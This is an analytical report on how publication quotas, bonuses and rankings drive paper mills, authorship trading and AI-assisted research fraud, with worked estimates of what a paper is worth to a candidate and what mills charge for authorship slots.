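# Publication incentives and AI-assisted research misconduct

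## Background: how papers are rewarded, sold and retracted

Research misconduct is dishonesty in carrying out or reporting research. Sometimes a lone scientist invents data, but there is also a trade in papers, which exists because many universities, hospitals and governments attach degrees, jobs, promotions, grants or bonuses to research output. Such an arrangement is an evaluation rule, and one that sets a minimum number or type of papers is a publication quota. Paper mills are businesses that sell mass-produced or fabricated papers, or places in their author lists, to people who need to satisfy these rules. Generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text and images on request, has made plausible papers much cheaper to produce for both the mills and their customers.

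A doctor at Fuwai Hospital in Beijing told reporters that a highly respected senior surgeon missed promotion to head surgeon simply because he had no papers in international journals, according to Caixin Global's *Accusations of Plagiarism Rock China's Academia* (2016).

Someone in that surgeon's place can write a paper, buy one or generate one with AI, and each would fill one line on the promotion form. Writing a paper takes data and time, and another doctor told Caixin Global that hospital staff had little time for laboratory work. Papers are also for sale. In May 2020, police in the city of Taizhou broke up a group that had sold papers to more than 1,000 medical staff across China, according to Caixin Global's *China Was the Source of 370 Retracted Scientific Papers, Nature Reports* (2021). Most of the group's ghostwriters had only a school diploma. More recently, OECD's *AI-Driven Mass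 Production of Fake Academic Papers Exposed in China* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, collects press reports of ghostwriters who produced 30 papers a day with AI. The surgeon could use the same tools without a ghostwriter.

### What each party gains from one more paper

An author submits a paper to a journal, the journal publishes it, and a database indexes it. Employers and the compilers of university rankings then use the database's records. Almost everyone involved benefits a little from each additional paper.

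Chemistry World reported a survey of 48,000 Chinese researchers in which more than 93% said promotion was their major motive for publishing.

Publishers often charge authors a fee for each accepted article, so they earn more by accepting more papers. In *Paper Mills*, Dorothy Bishop, an emeritus professor of neuropsychology at Oxford, argues that mills depend on demand from authors desperate for publications and from publishers who want a bigger market (Bishop, 2026). Individual editors can profit too. Brokers, who arrange publication of mill papers, write to editors with offers. Library Learning Space (2025) reproduces a report on one agency in Nanjing that promised an "expedited processing fee" of $500 to $1,000 for each accepted manuscript. Bishop says the easiest approach for a mill is to get its own person appointed as an editor.

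Indexing is a journal's inclusion in a database such as Scopus or Web of Science. Employers treat it as a sign that a journal is respectable. South China Morning Post's *China’s booming grubby business of doctoring peer reviews for medics and scientists* explained that promotion for Chinese doctors depended heavily on publishing in influential journals, such as those in the Science Citation Index (now part of Web of Science). The database owners sell subscriptions, which are more useful when they cover more journals. But the owners also have a reason to keep out junk, since an index that includes anything is worth little. They occasionally remove a journal, which is called deindexing.

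An author's employer also gets credit for a paper, because rankings count papers and citations by the institution named on them. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Yuan for writing articles* (2017) reports that Jeroen Huisman, who studies higher education at Ghent University, asked out of curiosity about a visiting professorship in China and received a draft contract. According to Times Higher Education's *Cash-for-publications is ‘common practice’*, the contract offered him more than £35,000 to list publications under the Chinese university's name and required only two visits to the campus. An institution that gains in this way has little incentive to scrutinize its own staff. *Research misconduct in China* (Ernst, 2024) quotes an associate dean who told interviewers that universities should "not be overly stringent in identifying and punishing research misconduct", because strictness got in the way of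 scholars' efficiency. Here someone with authority over misconduct cases puts publication targets ahead of strict enforcement, though one dean's remark can't establish how common that attitude is.

### Metrics and retraction

A promotion committee that cannot read every candidate's work uses metrics, which are numbers used in place of a judgement of quality. The simplest is a count of papers, and two others come up often.

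A journal's impact factor for a given year is the number of citations that year to anything it published in the previous two years, divided by the number of articles and reviews it published in those two years. A journal with 600 citations to 200 articles has an impact factor of 3, the level that the overworked doctor in the Caixin story thought hopeless. The figure covers the whole journal, so an author gets the same credit for an uncited paper as for a heavily cited one in the same journal.

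A researcher's h-index is the largest number h for which h of their papers have at least h citations each. Someone whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4. One more citation to the fourth paper and four more to the fifth would raise it to 5. Popular Science's *Fake papers are contaminating the world’s scientific literature* describes a market that sells both citations and authorship.

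A retraction is a journal's public notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. The paper usually stays online with a label. Retraction applies to a single paper, unlike deindexing, which applies to a whole journal. Retraction Watch, a news site that follows retractions, had more than 59,000 retractions in its database by May 2025, according to its *Weekend reads* (2025).

A paper can be unsound without appearing in that database. In *Beyond Retractions*, McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre (2026) examined the Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network, a fabricated research collective active mainly from 2019 to 2022. They found 120 publications, in 56 journals from 12 publishers, that named the network as an affiliation or funder or in the acknowledgements. Half of them had at least 41 citations. Journals had retracted three papers linked to the network, and at the end of 2025 the rest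 were still in the major databases without any notice. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes a later analysis of nearly 2,000 papers with a coauthor linked to the network, which found that patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite them. Such papers can therefore harm patients well before any journal acts.

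### What counts as misconduct

US federal rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, so they exclude honest mistakes. Fabrication is making up data or results. Falsification is changing or leaving out real data, or manipulating materials, equipment or images, so that the paper no longer matches what happened. In interviews that Ernst quotes, one researcher admitted to buying access to an official archive and then altering the data to fit the hypotheses. Plagiarism is taking another person's words, ideas or results without credit.

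Authorship trading is the buying or selling of a place in a paper's author list. Sellers advertise these places, called authorship slots, by number, such as third author of six. BioEdge's *China’s black market in scientific papers* (2025) reports that buyers on the Chinese market that the journal *Science* investigated in 2013 could pay for a slot on a paper that other scientists had written. The research in such a paper may be genuine, in which case an auditor who checked only the data would find nothing wrong.

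A suspicion of misconduct is also different from a finding. Readers of a Chinese paper on endometriosis, a disease that usually affects women, noticed that 64 of its 100 patients were men. This was a screening flag, a sign that something might be wrong. *Two gynecologists punished for research misconduct* (Guo, 2025) reports the later finding by the authors' hospital, which investigated, confirmed misconduct, demoted the first author and temporarily barred both authors from applying for research projects. The hospital's announcement does not indicate that the paper came from a mill or an AI system, and absurd data alone would not establish either.

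### Four things that people confuse

Talk of "AI papers" runs together at least four cases, and a rule that treats them alike will punish some of the wrong people.

The mildest kind of AI use is help that many journals permit. A researcher with a real study has a language model correct the English or draft some analysis code, declares this where the journal asks for it, and stays responsible for the result. But a *Nature* survey that Retraction Watch linked to in May 2025 found researchers split on whether AI should write papers.

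Undisclosed AI writing breaks a journal's disclosure rule. Retraction Watch keeps a list of papers with evidence of ChatGPT's wording, which had nearly 100 entries by that same month. Such wording can indicate where the prose came from, but not whether the experiment took place. A careful study by someone who writes poor English could be listed too.

A formulaic paper puts new variables into a fixed template, usually with open data. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* (Mainous, 2025) describes how this is done with large public health surveys, which have recently drawn a surge of such papers. The method is to build a grid of variables, correlate each with all the others, and write up whatever is statistically significant. If a survey offers 40 exposures and 25 diseases, there are 1,000 pairs to test. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of them would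 look significant even if no exposure were related to any disease. Each of those 50 could become a paper that has real data and correct calculations but no value. None of this involves fabrication, but an author who hides the other 950 tests is misleading the reader.

Research is fabricated when it reports a study that never happened or data that no study produced. People can fabricate research without AI, as the Taizhou ghostwriters showed, and fabricated papers, too, can follow a template. Jennifer Byrne, a cancer biologist, noticed a run of similar papers on a rare gene in which the genetic sequences did not match the gene. According to Bishop, she and Cyril Labbé then used a computer to search 12,000 papers on human genes and found wrong sequences in 700. These papers and the survey papers both look mass-produced, but they differ in their data.

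Definitions of a paper mill differ because mills sell both papers with fraudulent data and papers without it. The BMJ's *AI for detecting paper mill papers* (2026) emphasizes manuscripts engineered to look legitimate, often with fabricated, manipulated or duplicated data. Mainous holds that mill papers need not contain fraudulent data. In either case, the buyer has engaged in authorship trading.

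AI-assisted misconduct is fabrication, falsification, plagiarism or authorship trading carried out with generative AI. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* describes a probable case. Three software researchers found what looked like a reworded copy of their preprint under the names of six people who did not exist. One of the researchers thought it read as though somebody had asked ChatGPT to rephrase the paper and change nothing else. This is plagiarism whichever tool did the rewording, though the software made it quick.

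### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two social scientists described the problem with metrics in the 1970s, though neither was writing about paper counts. One was the economist Goodhart (1975), whose *Problems of monetary management* dealt with the money supply. Central banks had targeted the measures of money that seemed to track national income most steadily, and the relationship then broke down worst for those measures. Goodhart proposed that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart called his original a throwaway line based on limited observation. He added that authorities that have set a target want to show success and may go easy on people who manipulate it, which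 the popular version leaves out.

The psychologist Donald Campbell stated two laws in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976): the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the Soviet nail factory, which made the largest nails when planners judged it by weight and the smallest when they judged it by number. He described his evidence as mostly anecdotal.

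Goodhart's law predicts that paper counts become less informative once they are rewarded. Suppose that before a hospital had a quota, doctors with five papers were better researchers, on average, than doctors with none. Once the fifth paper brings a promotion, doctors who lack the ability or time to do the research find another way to reach five, and the count becomes a weaker indicator of research ability. This can happen without cheating. A 2023 study of Britain's performance-based research funding, cited in Semafor's *Chinese scientists admit to faking research over institutional pressure*, found that papers published just before an assessment deadline appeared in lower-impact journals and drew fewer citations, a pattern that rushed but honest work would produce.

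Campbell's pair of laws implies that research itself will be damaged, as when brokers put editors on their payroll or medical reviews pool invented patients with real ones. The nail factory example also suggests that the kind of damage will depend on the target. A plain count of papers favours many thin ones, while a rule weighted by impact factor makes a place in a prestigious journal worth more, so mills charge more for slots in those journals.

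Neither law is quantitative, so a ministry cannot use them to work out how large a reward has to be before people cheat, or how much of the resulting literature is fraudulent and how much merely lacks substance. Evidence is also needed to tell whether a particular quota causes misconduct.

### Who has to judge an evaluation rule

Ministries write promotion rules for whole countries, universities and hospitals apply those rules or add their own, and funders decide what counts as a track record. Ranking bodies set the criteria for ranking institutions. Reese Richardson, who studies scientific publishing at Northwestern University, told JMIR that paper mills also serve people applying for visas or medical school. Some of the people who rely on paper counts in those decisions may not think of themselves as evaluators of research.

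Conference organisers also belong on the list, since a conference paper can matter more than a journal article in some fields. Pirelli (2026), in *Opening Pandora's box*, matched publication offers on social media with the proceedings of conferences run under the name of IEEE, the engineering society, and identified 2,062 papers in 366 proceedings. These papers made up 23.51% of the total at the worst-affected conference. In May 2026, at a medical conference in Copenhagen, an Indonesian woman allegedly changed her name tag and appearance to pass as another person while presenting studies that critics suspect of containing fabricated data and AI-generated material. *How cheap AI is undermining Indonesia’s academic credibility* (Yuniar, 2026) reports that Indonesia's higher education ministry set up a team to examine earlier papers by the people involved, and that the case revived complaints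 about promotion by publication. The organiser had to judge a presentation and the ministry had to judge a publication record, while the promotion rule behind both was a separate issue.

Whoever is responsible for an evaluation rule has to answer these questions, and the order matters:

1. What is one more paper worth under the rule, to the author and to the institution?
2. What does a fraudulent paper cost, including the risk of detection, and for whom is it therefore a good bargain?
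3. How has generative AI changed that cost?
4. How many of the papers that the rule counts are fraudulent?
5. Does the rule cause the fraud, or would much the same people cheat without it?
6. When a particular paper looks suspect, what would settle the matter?
7. Which penalties, or which changes to the rule, have reduced fraud where somebody tried them?

This section begins with the value of a paper because its price means little without it. A price that looks absurd beside a small bonus may be trivial beside a lifetime's difference in salary. We also need to ask why people buy papers before choosing a remedy. If a quota drives the buying, an employer can remove the motive by changing the quota. If the buyers would have cheated under any rule, the employer would do better to spend the effort on checking papers, and abolishing the quota might only move the fraud to whatever the committee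 counts next.

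## Working out what an evaluation rule pays for a paper

An evaluation rule rarely states what a paper is worth, so an auditor has to work it out. A first estimate requires four facts: who the rule applies to, what it counts, whether anyone checks the quality of what it counts, and what happens to people who meet the requirement and to those who don't.

### Reading a rule

India's National Medical Commission sets the promotion rules for teachers in medical colleges in its *Medical Institutions (Qualifications of Faculty) Regulations, 2025*, which have been in force since the middle of that year. In broad specialties such as general surgery, an assistant professor normally serves four years before becoming an associate professor and must publish two papers in that time. Becoming a professor takes another three years and two more papers. In narrower specialties such as neurosurgery, the first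 promotion takes only two years, so the two papers must be published in half the time.

Original papers, meta-analyses, systematic reviews and case series count if the journal is in one of several databases, including Medline, Scopus and the Directory of Open Access Journals. A letter to the editor doesn't count. The candidate must also be among the first three authors. On a paper with six authors, the third author therefore gets the same credit as the first under this rule and the fourth gets none, which matters in a market where authorship slots are sold by position.

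The regulations use database indexing as the check on quality and don't require anyone to read the two papers. A college's selection committee may well read them, but a candidate with two indexed papers meets this condition whatever the papers contain.

An assistant professor needs two papers to advance by this route, and a third doesn't improve eligibility. However, a specialist with a postgraduate degree and ten years in a government hospital of at least 220 beds can become an associate professor with no papers, and takes a course in research methods afterwards. The two papers are therefore of little value to that specialist, but a colleague without the ten years may need them to advance. The exception is easy to miss because it is in a note to a table at the end of the regulations.

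### Thresholds

The medical colleges' rule sets a threshold. A fixed number of papers makes an applicant eligible, and further papers add nothing. Under this kind of rule, the motive to publish is strongest for people just short of the number, particularly when an application date is close. The rule also favours the easiest paper that counts, because a better one brings no extra reward.

India applies a larger threshold outside medicine. The University Grants Commission's *UGC Regulations on Minimum Qualifications for Appointment of Teachers* (2018) set these minimums for people whom universities recruit directly in most arts and science subjects:

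| Post | Experience | Papers | Research score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associate professor | 8 years | 7 | 75 |
| Professor | 10 years | 10 | 120 |

The papers must be in peer-reviewed journals or journals on the commission's list. The research score is a points total, and a candidate must reach both the required number of papers and the required score. Someone with seven papers and 70 points still has a reason to want an eighth paper, so an auditor who looked only at the paper count would misjudge who falls short of the requirements. In music and the other arts, a professor needs six papers, and an accomplished performer can qualify through a separate route with no publication minimum.

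The commission can withhold grants from a university that breaks these regulations, so the university has its own reason to enforce the count. In announcing the new rules, the Ministry of Human Resource Development (2018) said it had added the research score for universities "to improve research output". It kept promotion in colleges more focused on teaching.

It is unclear whether these figures still bind every new appointment. An official answer in the Parliament of India described a draft replacement, with comments due by 5 February 2025. *UGC Regulations* (Bakshi, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the Supreme Court was still considering a dispute over an associate professorship under the 2018 text. That case, about whether time spent on a PhD counts as teaching experience, doesn't prove that the 2018 text governs new appointments. A university's current job advertisement is a safer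 guide to its requirements.

Thresholds also apply to degrees. Russia's 2013 government decree on academic degrees, as first issued, required at least two papers in approved journals for the degree of candidate of sciences, roughly a PhD, and three in the humanities and social sciences. The higher doctorate required ten or fifteen. In India, part of a paper's value to people who registered for a doctorate before July 2009 is that it can help exempt them from the national eligibility test for lecturers. The exemption has several conditions, one of which is two papers from the doctoral work, at least one of them in a refereed journal.

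### Payments per paper

A payment per paper has no threshold, so the tenth paper earns as much as the first. People who can produce papers quickly have the most to gain, including those who already hold a senior post.

China ran the best-documented system of this kind until its ministries acted against it in 2020. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) collected 168 bonus policies from 100 Chinese universities, covering 1999 to 2016. The physics department at Nanjing University started the practice around 1990, paying $25 for each paper in Web of Science. The university then led the country's publication table for seven years in a row, and other universities copied its policies. By the end of the period, the bonus for a single paper ranged from $30 to $165,000.

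Some universities paid the same amount for every indexed paper, which gave researchers a reason to choose the easiest journal. More tied the bonus to the journal's impact factor or its rank within the field, and a few paid by citations. The averages that Quan and colleagues calculated for 2016 show that bonuses rose steeply with the journal's standing, and that less prestigious universities paid more despite having much smaller budgets.

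| Journal | 39 elite universities | 73 second-tier universities | Other universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* or *Science* | $38,846 | $53,823 | $63,187 |
| *PNAS* | $2,704 | $4,113 | $5,488 |
| *PLOS One* | $401 | $783 | $1,661 |
| *LIBRI* (a library science journal) | $216 | $434 | $642 |

The column headings give the size of each tier, but the averages come only from the universities sampled within it. The sample depended on which documents the researchers could find, and it over-represented the stronger ordinary universities. Still, the difference makes sense, because elite universities already had plenty of papers and were cutting payments for minor journals, while ordinary universities wanted more papers. Zhejiang University's bonus for a paper in the *Journal of Documentation* fell from $525 in 2002 to nothing in 2010, while its bonus for *Nature* or *Science* rose from $6,000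 to $45,000 by 2015.

Of the 168 policies, 118 let only the first author claim the reward, and 22 of those also required that person to be the corresponding author. Another 25 paid other authors only for papers in particularly prestigious journals, such as *Nature* and *Science*. Only 13 rewarded later authors for every eligible paper, sometimes at a reduced rate. A middle author might therefore get no bonus for a paper that would satisfy a promotion rule.

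Gao, a chemistry professor at Heilongjiang University, published 279 papers in a single crystallography journal and collected more than half of the publication bonuses the university paid between 2004 and 2009. Gao's laboratory did this without fraud, by repeatedly finding new crystal structures and reporting them to the same journal. Quan and colleagues describe this as a displacement of goals, in which the bonus replaces the research question as the aim of the work. They also credit bonuses with China's rapid growth in publications, but did not test whether universities that paid more published more.

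### Competition for rank

Candidates may also compete for a limited number of posts. An extra paper then has some value however many a candidate already has, because it might put them ahead of a rival. It also makes the rival's record look weaker, so everybody can publish more without anybody's chances improving. No regulation states how many papers a candidate needs to win a post, because that depends on who else applies.

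Senior posts in Chinese hospitals work partly in this way. For the top two titles, associate chief physician and chief physician, the National Health Commission's *Basic Standards for Evaluating the Professional Titles of Health Workers* set minimums for clinical work but not for papers. A general surgeon who wants to become an associate chief physician needs 400 half-day outpatient sessions with at least 15 patients each, 1,500 discharged patients and 800 operations. The candidate's record also includes five to ten difficult cases, some of which the assessors draw at random. A paper is one of seven kinds of work that a candidate can submit as representative. Others include a surgical video, a patent and a health article for the public.

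These standards are part of a 2021 reform of medical titles that provinces were still applying in 2025. The Liaoning Provincial Health Commission's *Notice on the 2025 Evaluation of Senior Professional Qualifications in Health* (2025) cites the 2021 guidance and tells assessors not to judge by papers alone. *Requirements for Representative Works in Medicine*, a list from the Liaoning city of Fushun, accepts clinical research that leads to a technical standard if the doctor is among the first five contributors, or the first three for a chief physician. A place near the top of the contributor list can therefore be valuable even where doctors don't have to publish a paper.

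Hospitals can ask for more than the national minimum. Peking University Health Science Center (2022) issued rules, effective from January 2023, that let its affiliated units set stricter conditions. Under these rules, a prospective chief physician can meet the research condition with a high-quality paper as first or corresponding author, or by leading a provincial research project, editing an influential textbook, developing a new treatment or drafting a clinical guideline. Three experts, at least two of them from outside, then assess at least five pieces of the candidate's work. For an associate chief physician, the requirement is two experts and three pieces.

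But meeting these conditions only makes a candidate eligible to apply. The centre chooses among eligible candidates according to the posts available, and anyone who fails twice at the centre's level or the university's cannot apply again. A doctor on a second attempt may therefore value one more good paper highly, although the rules don't require it. The clearest publication requirement applies at a lower rank. A technician seeking the intermediate title must have a first-author paper in a formally published journal, with no alternative, and no outside expert has to review the paper.

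The margin between winning and missing promotion can be small. *Practice of Quantification Evaluation for the Senior Professional Title Promotion of Physicians* describes a scoring system with 99 indicators, which researchers tested on one year's candidates at a large Shanghai hospital. Doctors who had been promoted averaged 8.54 points, and those who had not averaged 8.22. This was a simulation run after the promotion decisions, so the scores did not affect them. It still suggests that when records are this close, a modest advantage on any indicator that assessors notice could change the outcome.

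### What doctors and scientists think the rules reward

Written rules can differ from what committees do. Two large surveys give some evidence of practice, though both are older than the 2021 standards. *Professional title promotion among clinicians* (Liu, Yang and Fan, 2016), an abstract in *The Lancet*, analysed questionnaires from 6,953 clinicians across China. Research achievement was decisive for promotion according to 67.3% of them, and performance at work according to 38.8%. Some must have named both, since the figures add up to more than 100%. When asked about pressure, 70.7% attributed it to the desire for promotion and 66.7% to tension with patients. Many also said they would consider illicit means of getting promoted.

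These answers are consistent with official criteria of the time. In Guangxi, a region in southern China, the regional title reform office's *Notice on Evaluation Conditions for Senior Professional Qualifications in Health* (2017) included published papers and books of a high standard among the criteria for chief physicians.

In a survey of 48,000 researchers by the China Association for Science and Technology, which repeats it every five years, more than 93% named promotion as their major motive for publishing. Nearly half also thought the official way of appraising research was misleading, according to Zuo in *Most Chinese scientists write academic papers to get promoted, survey finds*. Zuo's article opens by claiming that most researchers write papers purely for promotion, but the answers don't establish that, because a scientist can have promotion as a major motive and still want to find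 something out. Chemistry World adds that fewer researchers were happy with their income than in the previous round, even though salaries had risen by about 20%.

Neither survey measured what a promotion was worth. Coda Story printed a message from a doctor to a blogger who exposes paper mills: "Without papers, you don't get a promotion." The same article mentions junior doctors' low salaries, poor benefits and lack of social status, only some of which can be counted in yuan.

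### From a university ranking to a personal target

Universities compete for rank and pass the pressure on. Achal Agrawal, founder of the watchdog India Research Watch, told Murray (*The quiet crisis in academic publishing*, 2026) that rankings affect how many students a university attracts and what it can charge them.

The main rankings reward publications in different ways. In their 2025 editions, the Shanghai ranking gave 20% of its score to the number of indexed papers, 20% to papers in *Nature* and *Science*, and 20% to the number of highly cited researchers on the staff. Times Higher Education gave 30% to citation-based measures and 5.5% to papers per member of staff. QS gave 20% to citations per member of staff and 30% to a survey of academics' opinions. A university that only adds papers will gain most directly in the Shanghai ranking, while uncited papers don't raise the QS citation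 measure. Ranking bodies revise their weights, so an audit of a university's target needs the weights from the edition that the target refers to.

India's University Grants Commission has also given rankings a legal role. Under its regulations, a PhD from a foreign university that has ever been in the top 500 of any of these three rankings can qualify its holder to be an assistant professor without taking the national test. Even one appearance in the top 500 therefore has lasting commercial value for a foreign university that recruits Indian doctoral students.

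Suppose a university with 1,000 academics wants to raise its output from 800 indexed papers a year to 1,000, so its president tells each academic to publish one. If five colleagues share every paper and each of them claims it, everyone can meet the personal target with 200 papers in total, which is 800 short of the university's target. Managers can bring the two targets into line by giving credit only to the first or corresponding author, as most of the Chinese bonus policies did, but this also makes first authorship the position worth buying.

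Some employers go further and publish how many papers of one kind equal one of another. The Thapar Institute of Engineering & Technology's *TIET & LMTSM Recruitment & Promotion Policy 2020* (2020), from a private Indian university, counts one paper in the Science Citation Index as equal to five in Scopus-indexed journals or leading conferences. A candidate who could meet the requirement with either kind should be willing to pay up to five times as much for a Science Citation Index paper as for one of the others, if both are equally safe to buy.

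### A promotion threshold in money

To turn a threshold into money, an auditor needs the gain in pay from promotion, the number of years it will last, and the difference that the papers make to the chance of getting it. Future pay also needs discounting, because money now is worth more than the same money later. If promotion adds G a year for T years and the discount rate is r, the gain today is

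G × (1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r

and the value of reaching the threshold is that amount multiplied by the increase in the probability of promotion.

In India, G is relatively easy to find because the government fixes pay scales for each rank. Mittal (2026), in *University Must Honour Teachers, Can't Deviate From UGC Regulations On Payscale*, reported a Supreme Court ruling that universities can't depart from these scales. Chinese salaries from around 2012 make a more useful illustration because they can be compared with the bonuses. Quan and colleagues cite a basic salary of about $3,100 a year for a newly hired professor and an average of about $8,600 for all professors.

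The example rests on these assumptions:

- The rule is invented. It requires two papers, and the candidate meets every other condition.
- Promotion raises pay from $3,100 to $8,600, a gain of $5,500 a year. This is generous, since the gap between a new professor and an average one may cover more than one promotion.
- The candidate has 20 years left to work, with no later rises, and the extra pay arrives at the end of each year.
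- The discount rate is 5%.
- With both papers the candidate has a 50% chance of promotion, and without them none.
- Tax, status, better housing and the risk of getting caught are all left out.

An extra $5,500 a year for twenty years is worth about $68,500 today. Half of that is about $34,300, or roughly $17,100 for each of the two papers.

A paper's value to a particular candidate can differ widely from this average, though, because the candidate gets nothing until they cross the threshold. A candidate who already has one honest paper gets the full $34,300 from the second. If they would have written both papers within three years anyway, they gain only three years of extra pay, which is worth about $15,000, or $7,500 per paper.

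| Candidate's position | Gain from reaching two papers now | Gain per missing paper |
|---|---|---|
| Has none and would never write any | $34,300 | $17,100 |
| Has one and would never write another | $34,300 | $34,300 |
| Has none but would write both within three years | $7,500 | $3,700 |
| Already has two | $0 | $0 |

If the university instead ran a competition in which one more paper raised a candidate's chance of promotion from 20% to 25%, that paper would be worth 5% of $68,500, or about $3,400, even to someone who already had many papers. If candidates could be promoted without papers, as experienced hospital specialists in India can, the chance without papers would no longer be zero and every figure in the table would be smaller.

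The salary figures are in purchasing-power dollars, which adjust for lower prices in China, whereas the bonuses are converted at the ordinary exchange rate. Halving the salary figures is a rough but cautious correction. It reduces the $17,100 to about $8,600, nearly nine times the average bonus of $984 for a *PLOS One* paper in 2016. Even for the candidate who would soon have written the papers anyway, the corrected value is almost twice the bonus. A university that abolished its bonuses but kept such a threshold would remove only the smaller reward.

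The result depends most on the assumed pay rise and changes in proportion to it. If the rise is $1,000 a year instead of $5,500, the $34,300 falls to about $6,200. An auditor who knows the real salary scale can replace the assumed rise first. The result is the most that a candidate concerned only with money would pay for the missing papers if nobody ever found out.

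## Working out what a fraudulent paper costs and when it pays

Sellers usually ask far less than that maximum. But the buyer also takes risks, because the paper may never be published and an employer may find out where it came from. The price is easier to establish than these risks because sellers advertise it.

### Who sells and who buys

A fraudulent paper can involve a ghostwriter, a broker, a cooperating editor and several clients who share the author list. One firm can fill several of these roles. International Publisher, a Russian business, offered ghostwriting, falsified data and authorship slots on papers that journals had already accepted, according to Retraction Watch's *Revealed* (2021).

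Buying a place on an accepted paper is safer than buying a manuscript that still needs a journal. In China, ghostwriters on social media ask about 10,000 yuan ($1,400) for a paper aimed at an ordinary journal and 40,000 to 50,000 yuan for one aimed at a more prestigious "core" journal. They usually guarantee publication only for an extra fee, according to Chinascope's *Ghostwriting Epidemic in Chinese Medical Journals Raises Integrity Concerns*, which summarises a 2025 report by the state broadcaster CCTV.

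Sellers are easy to find. For Peetsalu's *Experiment* (2026), journalists at the Estonian broadcaster ERR posed as a computer scientist and contacted seven sellers who advertised on social media. Five replied within half an hour, and the most expensive paper cost $800, according to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills offered research paper authorship for up to $800* (2026). Sellers also contact researchers directly. In August 2026 the computer scientist Richard Fateman received an unsolicited email offering coauthorship of papers intended for prestigious journals. Retraction Watch's *A company named Springer that isn’t the publisher is offering authorship* (2026) traces the offer to a firm called Springer Journals Online, which uses a well-known publisher's name.

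### What an authorship slot costs

Until 2026, evidence about prices came from scattered examples. A Chinese firm in 2013 asked between $1,600 and $26,300 for a place on a paper in a Web of Science journal, and a Russian firm asked between €180 and €5,000 from 2019 to 2021. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) cites these figures and adds a collection of 18,710 advertisements from seven businesses, with 51,812 dated prices, from March 2020 to April 2026.

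The businesses operate in India, Iraq, Uzbekistan, Latvia, Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Three advertised on the messaging app Telegram and four on their own websites. Many advertisements repeat an earlier offer, so the prices cover 20,598 separate positions on 5,567 products. The Russian firm noticed the researchers monitoring it and added 17,763 fake contracts to its site. The researchers could recognise and exclude these because each had a price of zero and a purchase button that didn't work.

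For places on academic articles, taking only the latest price for each, they found:

| Author position | Slots with a price | Median price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,206 | $788 | $5,631 |
| Second | 4,376 | $676 | $5,068 |
| Third | 4,397 | $570 | $4,505 |
| Fourth | 2,995 | $560 | $3,379 |
| Fifth | 1,618 | $420 | $1,800 |
| Sixth | 154 | $463 | $1,550 |

The fifth author slot costs about half as much as the first. Later slots are too rare in the data to say much about. Richardson (2026), in *A scientific paper will cost you around $800*, estimates that all five slots on a five-author paper would cost around $3,000 at the median prices.

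The median price hardly changes between third and fourth author, even though India's medical colleges give credit only to the first three. But we can't infer much from these medians about how Indian buyers respond to that rule, because the Indian firm supplied only 210 of roughly 17,800 article slots, while the Russian firm supplied more than half.

Prices vary more between countries than between author positions. The Indian firm asked at most $200 for any author position, while the Uzbek firm asked between $100 and $2,000 for first authorship. The Russian firm asked the highest price. In Retraction Watch's *Buying a first author slot can cost you*, Richardson attributes the gap to differences in income. That is plausible, but with only one firm per country, it is hard to separate the effect of local incomes from differences in what the firms sold. The Indian firm dealt mainly in conference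 papers and small regional journals. Fraudsters had probably hijacked many of those journals by setting up copies of them, so the firm's lower prices may reflect a worse product.

Four of the seven firms never name the target journal, but give its index and rank, such as "Scopus Q1", meaning the top quarter of its field in Scopus. Scopus or one of its measures appears in 12,012 of the advertisements (64%) and Web of Science in 5,136 (27%). Only 21 mention PubMed or Medline, where doctors look for medical research. A few cite official journal lists in Ukraine, Kazakhstan or India. Clients seem to be buying whatever their evaluation rule counts, and many will apparently pay without knowing which journal they will appear in. The pattern goes back to at least 2019, when 303 of the 344 articles on sale at a Russian site were for journals in Scopus, according to Retraction Watch's *Russian site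 says it has brokered authorships for more than 10,000 researchers* (2019).

The Indian firm mainly offered authorship of textbooks, listing 257 of them and 88 articles. It also sold places on patents, copyright registrations and "national" awards. Richardson told Retraction Watch that patents count toward promotion in India. The price of first authorship of an "international" textbook fell from about $180 to $84 in the second half of 2022.

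These are all asking prices, and the data don't show which slots sold or for how much. Richardson and colleagues picked channels and websites that were easy to collect and process, and they ignored advertisements in images. Their sample also included no firms from China or Iran, which Richardson called "huge players". An auditor at a Chinese hospital should therefore look for local prices before relying on the $788 median.

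### Whether the paper appears

Researchers estimate a client's chance of getting a published paper by searching for the advertised titles. *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021) examined 1,009 offers from a Russian mill and traced 419 (42%) to publications by March 2022. *Hundreds of Paper-Mill Papers Peddled in Ads Were Later Published* (Brainard, 2026) reports that, in the study of IEEE conferences by Pirelli and others, nearly half of 4,407 advertised titles were later published and the cheapest slots cost $64. Yagmur Ozturk, who worked on the study, told Berroir (2026), in *« Si les éditeurs ne font rien, ils seront bientôt débordés »*, that the team had expected only about a hundred offers.

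Journalists at *Nature* got a much lower figure when they checked the BuyTheBy advertisements. They looked for about 400 of the advertised articles and found 53 with matching titles, or 13%, according to Research Information's *Paper mills expose global market for authorship fraud, Nature analysis finds*.

These shares probably understate a paying client's chance of publication. Mills change titles to protect their clients, papers often appear somewhere other than the advertised venue, and some titles presumably never found buyers. However, mills also sometimes copy titles from existing papers, which can inflate the shares, so a match means little unless the advertisement came first.

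Retraction Watch reports that in March 2024 the Iraqi firm offered places for $350 to $600 on a solar energy paper that it said had already passed revision at the journal *Energy Systems*. The journal published a paper with exactly that title in September. A client who buys after a paper has passed revision has little reason to fear rejection.

### Payments to editors

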